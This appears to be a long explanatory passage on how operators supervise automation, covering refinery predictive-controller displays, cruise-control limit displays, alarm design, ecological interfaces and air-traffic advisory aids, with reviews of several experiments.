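A supervisor who sees only the cursor has to guess that the target is at the cursor. A supervisor who also knows the command *u* can rearrange the equation and estimate the target as *y* + *u*/*K*, where *y* is the cursor position. If the cursor is at 10, *K* is 4 and the command is 8, the target should be at 12. In a simulation that included a realistic human delay of 0.14 seconds, knowing the command reduced the average error of the estimate by about 30 percent.

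In the experiment, one of the researchers acted as the automation and used a joystick to make a cursor follow a target. The target switched at unpredictable times between three moving paths. Ten participants watched the cursor and all three paths on another screen, and pressed a key to show which path they thought the cursor was following. They did this under three conditions: without access to the joystick command, while watching a second joystick that moved with the researcher's, and with a hand resting on that second joystick.

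| Access to the command | Time with the correct path selected | Delay in selecting it | Researcher's tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 s | 1.15 |
| Saw the joystick move | 84.7% | 0.56 s | 1.57 |
| Felt the joystick move | 88.3% | 0.49 s | 1.45 |

Only accuracy differed significantly, and only between seeing and feeling the command. Participants said that they ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting. Accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher when they felt the command than when they had no access to it, a difference too small to be convincing with ten people.

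The true benefit might be larger, because the researcher followed the target less accurately when the two joysticks were connected, which made the participants' job harder. But the participants had practised with a hand on the moving joystick and had no equivalent practice watching it, so the comparison between feeling and seeing is not entirely fair.

The method is attractive because it requires no new symbols, only some experience of steering. But it depends on the command having a single cause. Suppose a controller's command is the sum of two errors, *e*₁ + *e*₂, and the operator feels a command of 3. The errors could be 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 5 and −2. A refinery controller combines dozens of errors with forecasts and limits, so an operator who felt every valve movement would still have to find out what caused it.

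### Three displays for cruise control

A large driving-simulator experiment found much less benefit from feedback. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Acceptance of Connected, Automation-Assisted Cruise Control* (2018), 96 drivers each followed another car for about 23 minutes. The road had many curves, on which the adaptive cruise control often lost track of the car ahead and began to accelerate.

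The first of three displays showed only whether the cruise control was on. The second also showed "TRACKING" or "NO TRACK", and the third added a video of the road with a green box around the car the system was following. Half the drivers had ordinary adaptive cruise control. The other half had a cooperative version, designed to behave as if it were receiving information from the car ahead, so it accelerated more gently when its radar lost track. Sixteen drivers used each combination of cruise control and display.

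The researchers expected the tracking information to increase trust and use and to reduce workload, but it did none of these. Drivers kept the cruise control on about 98 percent of the time regardless of the display, and workload averaged 24 on a scale from 0 to 100. They did use the information, looking at the two tracking displays about 2 percent of the time, and more often when the gap to the car ahead was shrinking or already small. The longest glance lasted 0.73 seconds, below any danger threshold the researchers knew of.

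Changing the algorithm had a clearer effect. Drivers disengaged ordinary ACC by braking an average of 2.0 times, compared with 0.7 times for the cooperative version, which they also trusted more. Both versions lost track of the other car about 40 times on the curves, but only ordinary ACC then accelerated suddenly, which made drivers brake. In this case, the more capable algorithm seems to have been easier for drivers to use, even though its workings were no more visible.

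The experiment was unlikely to show much benefit from the displays. Drivers were told to keep the cruise control on whenever possible, which left little room for use to increase. They were also told in advance that the system could lose the car ahead on hills and curves and would then accelerate, so they already had the most useful information. The only other car on the road was in plain view, so the green box never helped anyone discover that the system was following the wrong car. The experiment is better evidence that a status display adds little for well-briefed drivers than that it would add little for a driver who had never read the manual.

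### What more feedback costs

The Federal Highway Administration found no sign that its displays distracted drivers, but recommended testing them in more complex traffic. An operator with many systems to watch has less spare attention. According to Daniel McFarlane, supervising autonomous services in the background unavoidably brings interruptions, and interruptions can cause mistakes in whatever the person was doing.

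Ho, Nikolic and colleagues explain in *Not Now! Supporting Interruption Management* that an alert often draws a person's attention away from a task before they can judge whether the alert matters. If it doesn't indicate how important it is, people may dismiss something urgent or drop their work for something trivial. The paper proposes indicating how urgent the waiting task is and which sense it will occupy.

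People who can postpone interruptions may put off something that can't wait. In an experiment by McFarlane that Sarter describes, people who could negotiate when to be interrupted were the most accurate on a continuous task. People who were interrupted immediately responded promptly but made more errors in that task.

A further problem with alarms, Norman complains, is that each instrument has a single threshold at which it sounds a buzzer or flashes a message, and there are too many of these unreliable warnings. In the invented autopilot example, the designer could lower the threshold from 18 degrees to 5 to give the crew more time. But if gusts pushed the wheel past 5 degrees on one flight in ten, and a real fault did so on one in 10,000, only about one alarm in 1,000 would indicate a fault, and pilots would quickly learn to ignore the alarm.

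An alarm that indicates whether a failure is possible, probable or certain could reduce this problem. Sarter says that under high workload this helps operators decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. A continuous display of effort would avoid the threshold, but the pilots would have to keep looking at it. Norman wanted something in between, like the conversation of a good crew, and admitted that nobody knew how to build it. The attempts he had seen either gave too little information or acted like a "back-seat driver" who second-guesses everything.

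Moving information to another sense relieves the eyes, but that sense has limits too. Some pilots in the vibration study missed signals while using the arm that wore the device. Lu and Sarter, in *Tactile Change Blindness in an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control Task*, studied how people fail to feel a change in a vibration when something else happens at the same moment, such as a button press or a steering movement. An operator taking over from automation is likely to be doing such things. People who expect a signal through one sense are also slower to detect it through another, so a designer who adds channels can't assume each will work as well as it did alone.

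Touch and peripheral vision can also convey only a limited set of features, as Hameed, Ferris and colleagues note in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, which tested 30 people with signals that carried information about a waiting task. A vibration on one side of the wrist or the other distinguishes two messages. Reporting which of a controller's 40 limits are active would take 40 such signals in a row, and the operator would have to remember them all and still would not know how the limits interact. A diagram can show many variables together, so representation aiding is the main way to convey their relationships.

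### Noticing a change and judging it

The pilots who felt a vibration knew that the mode had changed and usually knew which of two changes it was. Nobody asked them why it had changed or whether it should have. The participants in the joystick experiment could identify the path the cursor was following, but they could not tell whether it was the right one, because automation with the wrong coordinates would move towards them just as smoothly.

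In the fuel leak, noticing the problem was nearly enough. One odd reading led the crew to look out of a window, where they could see the cause, and they had time to do it. A refinery operator can't see the cause directly. If a screen shows that the controller has cut the feed, the reason may be a limit in a column far downstream, a clamp that a colleague set last week, or a bad model. The right response is to leave the controller alone in the first case, restore the limit in the second, and switch the controller off and call an engineer in the third.

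At Burnaby, an alert when the controller first lowered its target for the riser temperature would have given the operator hours of notice. That would have helped an operator who then checked the pressure difference across the catalyst valve, but one who mistook the falling temperature for a malfunction and clamped it would only have made the mistake sooner.

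## Representation aiding: making the algorithm's constraints visible

A refinery operator alerted that the controller has lowered the riser temperature still has to find out why, and may have to search more than 400 numbers. Adding more numbers would only lengthen the search. Representation aiding changes the form of the data so that the operator can see relationships they would otherwise have to calculate or remember.

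The boiling point of water depends on pressure. At 150 °C, water is liquid under ten atmospheres, where it boils at about 180 °C, but it would be steam under two, where it boils at about 121 °C. An operator with a thermometer and a pressure gauge must also know the boiling point at that pressure to tell which it is, however precise the gauges are. If a display plots temperature against pressure and includes the boiling curve, the operator only has to see which side of the curve the current reading is on.

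### Three principles for drawing a controller

Lee and Seppelt take three principles from the work of Guerlain and colleagues on the MPC Elucidator, a display for people who supervise predictive controllers:

- create visual forms whose emergent features match the higher-order relationships in the data;
- show each kind of data with a visual feature that suits it;
- put the data in a context that gives it meaning.

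A higher-order relationship is a combination of measurements that governs how the system behaves, such as the boiling point. An emergent feature is a visible pattern that arises from several data elements together, such as two lines being parallel. For the paper machine with the outdated model, a display could plot the predicted and measured moisture at the reel against the steam in section 4. The controller's model predicts that each extra unit of steam will lower the moisture by 0.5, but the moisture falls by only 0.1, so the lines would have visibly different slopes. If the model were right about the steam and something else had made the paper wetter by the same amount at every steam level, the lines would be parallel with a gap between them. The operator could then tell a wrong gain, which an engineer has to fix, from a steady offset, which the controller already corrects with each new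 measurement.

Lee and Seppelt recommend showing magnitude by position or size, because a change of colour or texture doesn't clearly show an increase or a decrease. Elnawawi and colleagues reproduce Jock Mackinlay's well-known ranking of visual features, in which position comes first for every kind of data. Colour hue comes second for categories but near the bottom for quantities.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* reproduces a screen from a refinery controller that shows the temperature of the regenerator bed as 579.3. To judge whether that is high, the operator has to find the limits of 400 and 600 elsewhere on the screen and do some arithmetic. A scale running from one limit to the other would provide this context directly, with a marker nine tenths of the way up.

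### Ecological interface design

These principles don't specify which relationships to draw. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed a way to choose them in *Ecological Interface Design* (1992). Operators of large plants sometimes face events that no designer anticipated, so they have no alarm or procedure to rely on. Even then, the plant conserves mass and energy, and its pumps and valves have limited capacity. An ecological interface shows operators these constraints on their work, from the plant's purposes down to its individual components.

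Suppose a tank takes in 8 litres of water per second and lets out 6. A conventional diagram would show the two flows and the level as separate readings. An ecological display might draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, and join their ends with a line. With equal flows the line is vertical. Here it slants, which means the tank should be gaining 2 litres per second. If the tank gains only 0.5, the level rises more slowly than the slant indicates, and the operator can see that 1.5 litres per second are unaccounted for. The display can reveal a leak this way even if nobody wrote an alarm for one.

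Vicente and his colleagues tested the approach with a simulated plant called DURESS. The participant uses eight valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep two reservoirs at set temperatures while meeting a changing demand for water. In the longest experiment, six people operated the simulation almost daily for six months. Three had a display of the equipment, much like a conventional plant diagram, and three had a display that also showed the mass and energy balances.

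Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Ecological Interface Design on Skill Acquisition*, reported that the two groups were about equally fast on average in normal operation. However, people with the conventional display were less consistent, and occasionally took much longer than usual on tasks they had been doing for months. The group with the balances also handled faults better. The balances therefore helped mainly in avoiding bad runs and dealing with abnormal events, where an operator's understanding should matter most.

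The same researchers later examined what the participants had learned. People who thought about the feedback from the ecological display developed a well-organised understanding of the plant, but those who only reacted to its shapes could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly. Bainbridge had a similar worry about displays that make everything obvious.

With three people per display, one unusual participant could change the result. Unlike the refinery's operators, the DURESS participants also controlled the process themselves and had no sophisticated algorithm to interpret. A predictive controller adds constraints that don't come from physics, such as clamps, costs and priorities, so even a perfect display of the physical process would leave them out.

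### What refinery operators had to read

The Elucidator was an attempt to show the controller's own constraints. Greg Jamieson, who later ran the nuclear simulator studies on the lumberjack effect, helped design it. The team began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what operators need to know and decide to do their work. Guerlain and colleagues concluded that tables of numbers spread over several pages did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control.

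The MIT slides show two of the old screens. One is the page for the regenerator bed temperature, which has around 30 values and settings for that single variable. Its present value, predicted value and limits are mixed in with tuning weights, ramp rates and the number of bad readings the controller will accept. According to the slides, a controller of this kind typically had 20 to 30 controlled variables, and the operator would have to call up each one separately.

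The other screen is the gain matrix, with 15 controlled variables down the side and ten manipulated variables and a disturbance across the top. An operator looking for the cause of a strange move can see there which variables affect which, but not whether any of them are near a limit. Guerlain, Jamieson and Bullemer (2005) note in their Honeywell patent, *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same*, that generally only process engineers, rather than operators, used such tables often.

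The patent also criticises earlier graphics, which showed the engineers' limits, the operator's limits and the current value as separate bars and lines. These took up so much space that only a few variables fitted on the screen, and operators still had to go elsewhere to change a limit. Trend charts had a similar problem, because anyone comparing many variables had to look at them one after another and remember the earlier ones.

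### The Elucidator, screen by screen

The redesigned screen combines an overview, a matrix and an area for examining or changing a variable. Its basic element is a small gauge for each variable. Two long bars across the gauge mark the limits set by engineers, and two shorter bars between them mark the limits set by the operator. A circle shows the current value, and its colour shows whether the value is inside the operator's limits, close to one of them or outside them.

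If the operator allows the controller the full range, the two pairs of bars merge into one. A clamp appears as two short bars close together between two long bars far apart. This is an emergent feature in Lee and Seppelt's sense, because no single bar shows the clamp. In the invented plant with the faulty column sensor, the operator had lowered a limit from 10 to 0. If 10 was also the engineers' limit, the gauge would show a short bar well below the long one, with the circle touching it. An operator starting a shift a week later could see the clamp without knowing its history.

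Small symbols on the gauge show whether the controller's objective is to maximise the variable, minimise it, return it to a resting value or hold it at a set point. Another symbol shows that a variable is "wound up", which, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, means that a valve is already fully open or closed.

| Part of the screen | Question it helps the operator answer |
|---|---|
| Overview, with alerts and small trend graphics | Is anything wrong, and how has it been developing? |
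| Bars and circle on the gauge | How much room does the controller have, and has an operator narrowed it? |
| Symbols on the gauge | Which way is the controller pushing this variable? |
| Matrix with a gauge beside each variable | What could be causing this change, and which variables can still move to correct it? |
| Area for details and changes | What happens if I change this limit? |

The matrix keeps the old table of relationships, and the gauges beside it show information the table lacked. On the paper machine, operators could use the reel moisture row and the section 5 steam gauge together to understand the apparent overshoot at the size press.

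A gauge can show a clamp but not why someone set it or whether the reason still applies. The MIT slides list logging and "what-if" questions among the ways to support interaction with the controller. *Human-Automation Interaction Strategies* (Guerlain, 2002) describes another technique, in which operators set temporary alerts for conditions they care about. An operator who clamped a column because of a bad sensor could set one for when the sensor returns to service.

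### The evidence for the Elucidator

Guerlain and colleagues present the Elucidator as a design case study. They say in their summary that good interface design can significantly reduce the complexity of operating advanced automation and lead to a better understanding of how it works, but they give no figures there for either effect. The redesign clearly removes steps, since an operator no longer has to find four limits on different pages and compare them. Whether it also improves joint performance would have to be measured.

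Answering this question would take an experiment that measured, for instance, how quickly operators find a forgotten clamp. As late as 2020, Ranjan and Kaisare wrote that few studies had tried to understand and quantify the difficulties operators have with these controllers, and the controller screen in their own testbed was a table.

The Elucidator's commercial history doesn't provide much evidence either. Elnawawi and colleagues learned from industry contacts that plants had not adopted it as widely as expected. Operators may not have found it useful, but it's equally possible that plants didn't want to pay to replace their screens.

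### Finding the cause among 108 variables

DAIS Lab's *L1a Visualization Example*, a set of slides from the University of British Columbia, gives a practitioner's view of what happened next. The author wanted "very simple improvements", such as an easy way to plot several variables on the same page, and assumed that someone had already solved the problem, but the only solution in the literature was the Elucidator.

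Some plants had made their own displays. *Building an Effective Operator Interface for Complex Apc Applications* describes displays for ethylene plants at ExxonMobil Chemical, where operators had too many controllers to watch at once. The displays emphasised the constraints currently limiting production because operators particularly wanted to know which ones these were. *Visualizing Industrial Multivariable Control Constraints In Operations* (2010) says that simple graphics dedicated to this purpose are common practice, but that the interactions between many constraints remain hard to understand.

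Elnawawi and colleagues developed two displays for the 108-variable controller at Burnaby. One shows the gain matrix as a heat map that the user can sort and filter. The colours show only the direction of each gain, with green for positive, red for negative and white for no effect. If colour showed size, nearly all the gains would look alike, because most are close to zero but their full range is over 1,000. Using colour for direction fits the principle about suitable features, because direction is a category.

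The simplification hides some useful information. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) includes a scaled extract from the Burnaby matrix in which a one-unit increase in the first manipulated variable raises the 14th controlled variable by 0.1256, while the same increase in the third raises it by only 0.0021. Both cells would be green. But to cancel the effect of a one-unit change in the first variable, the controller would have to move the third by about 60 units, which would disturb other variables. Part of the difference may come from the units of measurement, but an operator who relied on the colours could still mistake a very weak influence for a strong one.

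The other display, the Dynamic Constraint Map, has a row for each variable and a column for each moment. A cell is white if the variable is free, dark blue if it is at its upper limit and light blue if it is at its lower limit. Red means that the controller no longer enforces the variable's limits. Lee and Seppelt cite advice from Sidney Dekker and David Woods to highlight events, show history and let operators see patterns, and the map does all three.

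To find a cause, the user

1. picks a period that includes both normal and abnormal behaviour;
2. removes every variable whose status didn't change in that period;
3. groups the remaining rows so that variables with similar histories are next to each other;
4. reduces the gain matrix to the same variables, and looks for those that directly affect the problem variable;
5. plots these few as ordinary trends.

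For the sudden drop in feed rate in January 2020, the method reduced 108 variables to about 30. The trends and the reduced gain matrix then pointed to the column that removes ethane. Elnawawi and colleagues say that the method isolated the key variables in a few minutes. For the falling riser temperature in September 2019, the grouping placed the temperature next to the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator. That pressure difference was stuck at its limit whenever the temperature was below its usual value.

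There was no formal usability study, only informal comments from plant engineers. The two incidents had already happened, and no comparison group tried to solve them with ordinary charts. The method still requires knowledge of the process to choose among the last 30 variables. It is mainly for engineers who investigate a problem afterwards, and an operator may not have time for its five steps during an upset.

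Step 2 can also hide older clamps. If someone clamped a variable last week and it has been at its limit ever since, its status doesn't change during the period, so the user removes it along with the irrelevant variables. Elnawawi and colleagues say users can check these variables later. The Elucidator's gauge would show such a clamp at once, so the two displays complement each other.

### Predicting the effect of a clamp

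An operator who finds a clamp may still not know what removing it would do. The gain matrix can mislead here because it leaves out what else the controller is holding steady.

Engineers work around this with a calculation called partial pivoting. They take the controlled variables at a limit and the equal number of manipulated variables that are still free, and invert the part of the matrix that relates them. The result shows how the controller would move the free variables if one limit changed.

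The clamped plant from earlier is small enough to work through. The impurity and the column's pressure difference are at their limits, and both the feed and the temperature are free to move. The original gains are:

| | One more unit of feed | One more unit of temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Change in impurity measure | −1 | +1 |
| Change in column pressure difference | +2 | +1 |

From this table, an operator learns that feed raises the pressure difference and might conclude that the feed has to stay low. Inverting it gives the answer to a more useful question:

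| | Relax the impurity limit by one | Relax the column limit by one |
|---|---|---|
| Change in feed | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Change in temperature | +2/3 | +1/3 |

Relaxing the column limit by one unit therefore lets both the feed and the temperature rise by a third of a unit. At profits of 1 and 3 per unit, that adds about 1.33. Profit keeps rising at this rate until the column limit has been relaxed by six units, when the compressor reaches its own limit. The total gain of 8 equals the loss from the clamp, which had reduced the added profit from 13 to 5.

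A screen that showed "relaxing this limit would raise feed by 2 and add 8 to profit" would spare the operator all of this. The software in the 2011 patent uses pivoting to recommend which limits to relax, and Vargan and colleagues have since studied how the limits operators tighten affect a cracking unit's controller. But the calculation doesn't account for whether the sensor is working again, which only someone at the plant can find out.

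### Making the limit of a cruise control visible

A driver who supervises adaptive cruise control (ACC) has only a few variables to consider, but much less time. The most important limit of the ACC in Lee and Seppelt's chapter is that it doesn't brake harder than 0.2 g. Drivers can't see how much braking a situation requires, but they can see two related quantities, time headway and time-to-collision. Time headway is the gap divided by the driver's own speed, and time-to-collision is the gap divided by the closing speed.

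If the car ahead keeps a steady speed, the braking needed to avoid hitting it is

required braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

This is half the closing speed multiplied by the inverse time-to-collision, so it is a higher-order relationship. Consider a car travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a slower one:

| | Car ahead at 20 m/s | Car ahead at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
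| Closing speed | 5 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Inverse time-to-collision | 0.17 per second | 0.5 per second |
| Required braking | 0.04 g | 0.38 g |

The headway is the same in both cases, but the ACC can handle only one of them. A display that showed only the gap, or only a "following" light, would look the same in both.

Seppelt and Lee designed a display for the edge of the driver's vision that combines headway, inverse time-to-collision and closing speed in one graphic. The ACC's limits have a fixed position in the graphic, so the driver can see how close the situation is to them without reading a number or knowing the 0.2 g rule. In *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007), they compared driving with and without the display in a simulator. In simulated heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked too hard for the ACC, and in simulated rain the ACC's sensors sometimes failed.

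According to Lee and Seppelt, the display helped drivers detect failures faster and use the ACC more appropriately than the standard interface did. In traffic, drivers with the display switched the ACC off before problems arose. When the ACC reached its braking limit, they braked sooner and more consistently, and none crashed.

Seppelt and Lee's experiment is probably the most direct support for the handbook's claim that representation aiding can mitigate the tradeoff, although it comes from the people who made the claim and designed the display. Its result contrasts with that of the Federal Highway Administration's experiment, in which showing whether the ACC was tracking the car ahead made no difference. A tracking indicator shows only the ACC's present state, whereas Seppelt and Lee's display also shows how much margin is left. Differences between the experiments may also explain the contrast,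 since Seppelt and Lee's included failures in which the driver needed that margin, and the Federal Highway Administration gave its drivers a briefing that may have made the display redundant.

The display also helped people keep a better headway when they were driving manually, with no automation to understand. So at least part of its benefit may come from better information about the traffic, as in the air traffic study where a profile view helped controllers catch bad advice. This hardly matters for safety, but it does matter for the tradeoff, because the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from understanding the algorithm.

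In a later simulator study, *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* (2019), Seppelt and Lee compared continuous feedback with separate warnings. They concluded that continuous information about the ACC's state and its nearness to its limits helps drivers use it appropriately. This may be because a driver can still prevent some collisions after the ACC no longer can. If a car closes on another at 15 m/s, an ACC limited to 0.2 g of braking must start braking by a gap of 57 metres, while a driver who can brake at 0.8 g has until about 14 metres. The gap takes almost three seconds to close from 57 metres to 14, and a driver who has watched the margin shrink may be ready to brake in that time.

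The display can't give the driver more time than the situation allows. If the slow car comes into view only 30 metres ahead, because the car between them has changed lanes, the driver has about one second. When both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the closing speed and the required braking are zero, however close the cars are. But if the car ahead then brakes to a stop at 0.8 g, the one behind would need to brake at about 0.46 g from a gap of 30 metres. An ACC limited to 0.2 g could avoid a collision only if it had been following at a headway of nearly five seconds, far more than most drivers would accept.

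### When the picture is wrong

Designers must know a constraint before they can display it. This is easy for the ACC, because an engineer chose the 0.2 g limit. A refinery controller's gains are only estimates, and they can go out of date. On the paper machine with the outdated model, a heat map of directions would look the same as it did before the model went out of date. Pivoting would use the outdated gain to give the operator a precise but wrong prediction of what happens when they relax a limit.

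A good display can also make a bad model look convincing. Lee and Seppelt report that people tend to trust information that is concrete, consistent and well organised. They cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as response speed, photographs and a physical address.

Failed sensors cause a different kind of error. In the tank example, 1.5 litres per second were missing. A leak would produce the same picture as an inflow meter that reads 1.5 too high, but the operator would at least know that something is wrong. If the plant had no inflow meter and the computer calculated the inflow from the outflow and the level, the display would hide the leak, because the computed inflow would be 6.5 litres per second and the line would match the level perfectly. *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological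 Interface* (Reising and Sanderson, 2004) found that people diagnosed failures less well when an ecological display had only a minimal set of sensors behind it.

Operators lacked this kind of information during the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the operators had no indication of this and no instrument that showed the coolant level. They believed that the valve was closed and the level too high, so they overrode an emergency pump. A plot of the coolant's temperature and pressure against the boiling curve could have warned them that the water was starting to boil, even without a level gauge or a better valve indicator. However, the operators discounted readings from other gauges that contradicted what they believed, and they might have discounted the plot too.

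## Changing the algorithm or training the operator instead

Instead of improving the display, designers can make the algorithm do less or behave as people expect, and companies can train operators or remove the settings they misuse. These changes sometimes make a better display unnecessary, but they can also give up some of the algorithm's benefits.

### Making the controller simpler

The most direct remedy is to cut the number of functions, modes and special conditions. Lee and Seppelt think this works best where engineers have let modes and features accumulate. In the 737 simulator study, pilots could leave the approach mode in three ways, and six of the 20 pilots wrongly believed that pressing the approach button again was one of them. Making the button work that way would remove a common misunderstanding without affecting how well the aircraft flies, though a pilot might then leave the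 mode by accident close to the ground. Removing a whole mode has a bigger drawback, because pilots who used it have to do themselves what the mode did for them.

For a refinery, the equivalent is to replace one large model predictive controller (MPC) with several small ones. Forbes and colleagues describe what this gains:

- Each controller has fewer interactions, so people can judge more easily whether it is behaving well.
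- When performance drops, engineers have fewer models to check.
- A set-up error disables one controller and leaves most of the plant under control.
- If someone removes a variable from a controller, fewer others move in response, so the operator has a better chance of anticipating the result.

Boder adds that operators don't always isolate a problem, and tend to switch the entire controller off. A large controller therefore spends more time off than it needs to. Suppose a unit has four sections, and each has a problem 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. If operators turn off one large controller whenever any section has a problem, it runs 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, of the time. Four small controllers would each run 95 percent of the time. If the sections are equally valuable, splitting the controller is better overall as long as the small ones achieve more than about 86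 percent of the large one's benefit while running.

Whether they can achieve that depends on how strongly the sections interact. A controller with 40 manipulated and 60 controlled variables has 2,400 possible relationships between them. Four controllers, each with 10 manipulated and 15 controlled variables, cover 150 relationships each, or 600 in total, so no controller accounts for the other 1,800. This is harmless if nearly all of the 1,800 have zero gain. On the invented paper machine, where the two dryer sections affect each other, the MPC beat separate loops only while its model was accurate. Splitting a controller therefore loses the most performance where interactions are strong and engineers keep the models accurate.

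It also hands some coordination back to the operator. At Burnaby, the controller cut the feed at the front of the unit to protect a column far downstream. If that column had its own controller, with no authority over the feed, the puzzling automatic cut would disappear, but an operator would have to notice the column's trouble and cut the feed manually. The operator would also still need a display that showed when a small controller was nearing its limits.

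Engineers can also simplify the process models inside the controller. Forbes and colleagues say that many practitioners use a first-order model with a delay unless they have strong evidence that the process needs a more complex one. Someone who isn't a control expert can judge whether the first-order model's gain, delay and time constant are plausible, and adjust them by hand if the predictions don't match the data. Most users can't do this with a higher-order model.

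Forbes and colleagues accept that the simple model is very good but not optimal. For example, it can't represent a process that first moves the wrong way. Pumping cold water into a boiler drum collapses some of the steam bubbles, so the water level falls before it rises. A first-order model can only predict a wait followed by a rise, so a controller using one might respond to the fall by adding more water.

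A simple model helps the person who maintains the controller, who is often not an expert, keep the model accurate, so operators have fewer good reasons to turn the controller off. It doesn't make the controller's optimisation any easier for operators to follow. A display of the controller's reasoning can't keep the model accurate, but a display that compares predictions with measurements can help by showing when the model needs attention.

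### A cruise control that divides driving as drivers do

Lee and Seppelt's example of expectation matching, in which the algorithm behaves as operators expect, is the work of Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, who used drivers as the template for an adaptive cruise control (ACC). In outline, their method is:

1. Divide the task into the skills people already use. For controlling speed, these are holding a speed, following another car at a chosen headway, and braking to avoid a collision.
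2. Find quantities people can perceive that make them switch from one skill to another. Goodrich and Boer used time headway and inverse time-to-collision.
3. Measure where drivers switch.
4. Automate the skills on one side of that boundary and leave the other side to the driver.
5. Make the automation carry out its skills the way a driver would.

Experienced drivers already know when to switch from following a car to braking. Goodrich and Boer argue that if the ACC reaches its limit at the same point, drivers can use this skill to recognise that limit.

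To find the boundary, they put people in a driving simulator with ordinary cruise control set to 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The participants steered while other cars cut in front of them at different distances and speeds. Goodrich and Boer separated the moments when drivers braked from those when they didn't, and built two curves from them. One, which they call accuracy, measures how acceptable a closing rate is. It is the share of the non-braking moments in which the gap was closing at least that fast. The other, called liability, measures how objectionable a headway is, and is the share of braking moments in which the headway was at least that long. The model predicts braking when

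accuracy < *b* × liability

where *b* is a number chosen to fit the data. Suppose a car cuts in, and the gap closed this fast in only 20 percent of the non-braking moments. Suppose also that in 60 percent of the braking moments, drivers had at least this much headway. With *b* set to 1, the model predicts that the driver will brake, because 0.2 is less than 0.6. If the headway were so long that only 10 percent of the braking moments had matched it, the driver would be expected to leave the cruise control on.

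The rule classified over 85 percent of the simulator samples correctly. Goodrich and Boer then repeated the exercise with professional drivers in real cars on a test track, where the rule produced one false alarm and missed no braking. They chose *b* to fit the same data they were classifying, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse with new drivers.

These experiments show that drivers switch to braking at a fairly predictable boundary, but they didn't test whether drivers supervise an ACC better when its limits match that boundary than when they don't. To argue that they do, Goodrich and Boer rely on the long success of ordinary cruise control and on a 1995 simulator study by Nilsson of an ACC that could brake a little. Nilsson found that drivers expected too much of the system and that most waited for a warning before stepping in. Goodrich and Boer attribute this to the ACC doing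 part of the driver's braking, so that its limit no longer fell where drivers would naturally notice it. But drivers may also have waited because they knew a warning would come.

The matched design gives up some capability because it would slow the car only by engine braking and leave the brakes to the driver. If a car 30 metres ahead is 10 m/s slower, avoiding a collision takes a deceleration of about 0.17 g. The ACC in Lee and Seppelt's chapter could achieve this, since its limit is 0.2 g, but engine braking alone normally couldn't. Drivers would have to step in more often, but they would know better when to do so.

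For an attentive driver, this kind of matching could replace a display of the ACC's braking limit, but not an alert for faults. Goodrich and Boer exclude malfunctions from their analysis, and when a sensor fails in heavy rain, the gap to the car ahead gives the driver no cue. They also warn that an alert set at a point other than the driver's own boundary could encourage drivers to wait and see.

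The last step of the method concerns how the automation moves. Goodrich and Boer fitted cars with two simple controllers that based their braking on the difference between the actual and desired gap, and compared them with professional drivers. After a car cut in, the drivers first matched its speed and then adjusted the gap. The automation sometimes braked hard when the gap was barely closing. For example, if the desired gap is 30 metres and a car cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, the controller has a 10-metre error to correct, even though the cars are getting no closer. On another run, the automation braked, coasted and braked again. Test drivers found both behaviours unacceptable. This is evidence that people prefer familiar motion, but not that they understand it better. A more carefully tuned conventional controller might also have satisfied them.

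### Replaying people's own solutions

An air traffic control aid can recommend a change of heading or speed to keep two aircraft apart. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, reports that several attempts to introduce such aids failed because the people meant to use them didn't accept them. With Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, he tested whether people would more readily accept advice that matched their own way of solving a conflict, a match the researchers call strategic conformance.

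Imitating an individual's strategy with an algorithm is difficult, so the researchers used recorded human solutions instead. Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees, first solved conflicts by hand in short simulations. After two weeks of analysis, they came back and used what they thought was an automated aid. Half its recommendations replayed the participant's own solution to the same conflict. The other half came from a colleague who had solved that conflict differently but safely. The researchers had rotated the airspace and renamed the exit points, and participants reported afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

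| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Mean time to respond | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |

Both differences were statistically significant, and participants also said they agreed more with their own solutions. But acceptance rose almost as much when the traffic was complex, from 57.0 to 74.6 percent. Westin suggests that people under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully. If so, a high acceptance rate can reflect hurry as well as good judgement. The researchers told participants that every recommendation would resolve the conflict, so the experiment can't show whether advice in a familiar style makes people more likely to miss a mistake.

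Westin was most struck that participants rejected their own solution 64 of the 256 times they saw it. He looked for the reason in follow-up studies. In one, five experienced air traffic controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a person or a machine. They slightly preferred the human adviser in a questionnaire, but the simulation results showed no such preference.

Inconsistency seems a better explanation. Westin analysed how people had solved repeated conflicts and found that each person kept to the same broad strategy, such as sending one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but varied the details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. They also disagreed with one another. An aid that copied the exact heading from someone's last solution might therefore suggest a heading that person would not choose next time.

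Another follow-up, with nine trainees, varied the display as well as the advice. *Solution space* diagrams show which changes to an aircraft's course are safe and which lead to a conflict. The simpler version showed safe headings at the aircraft's current speed, and a fuller version showed more about how the two aircraft in conflict affected each other. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) reports that the trainees accepted their own solutions more often, to a similar degree as in earlier studies, but the difference wasn't significant.

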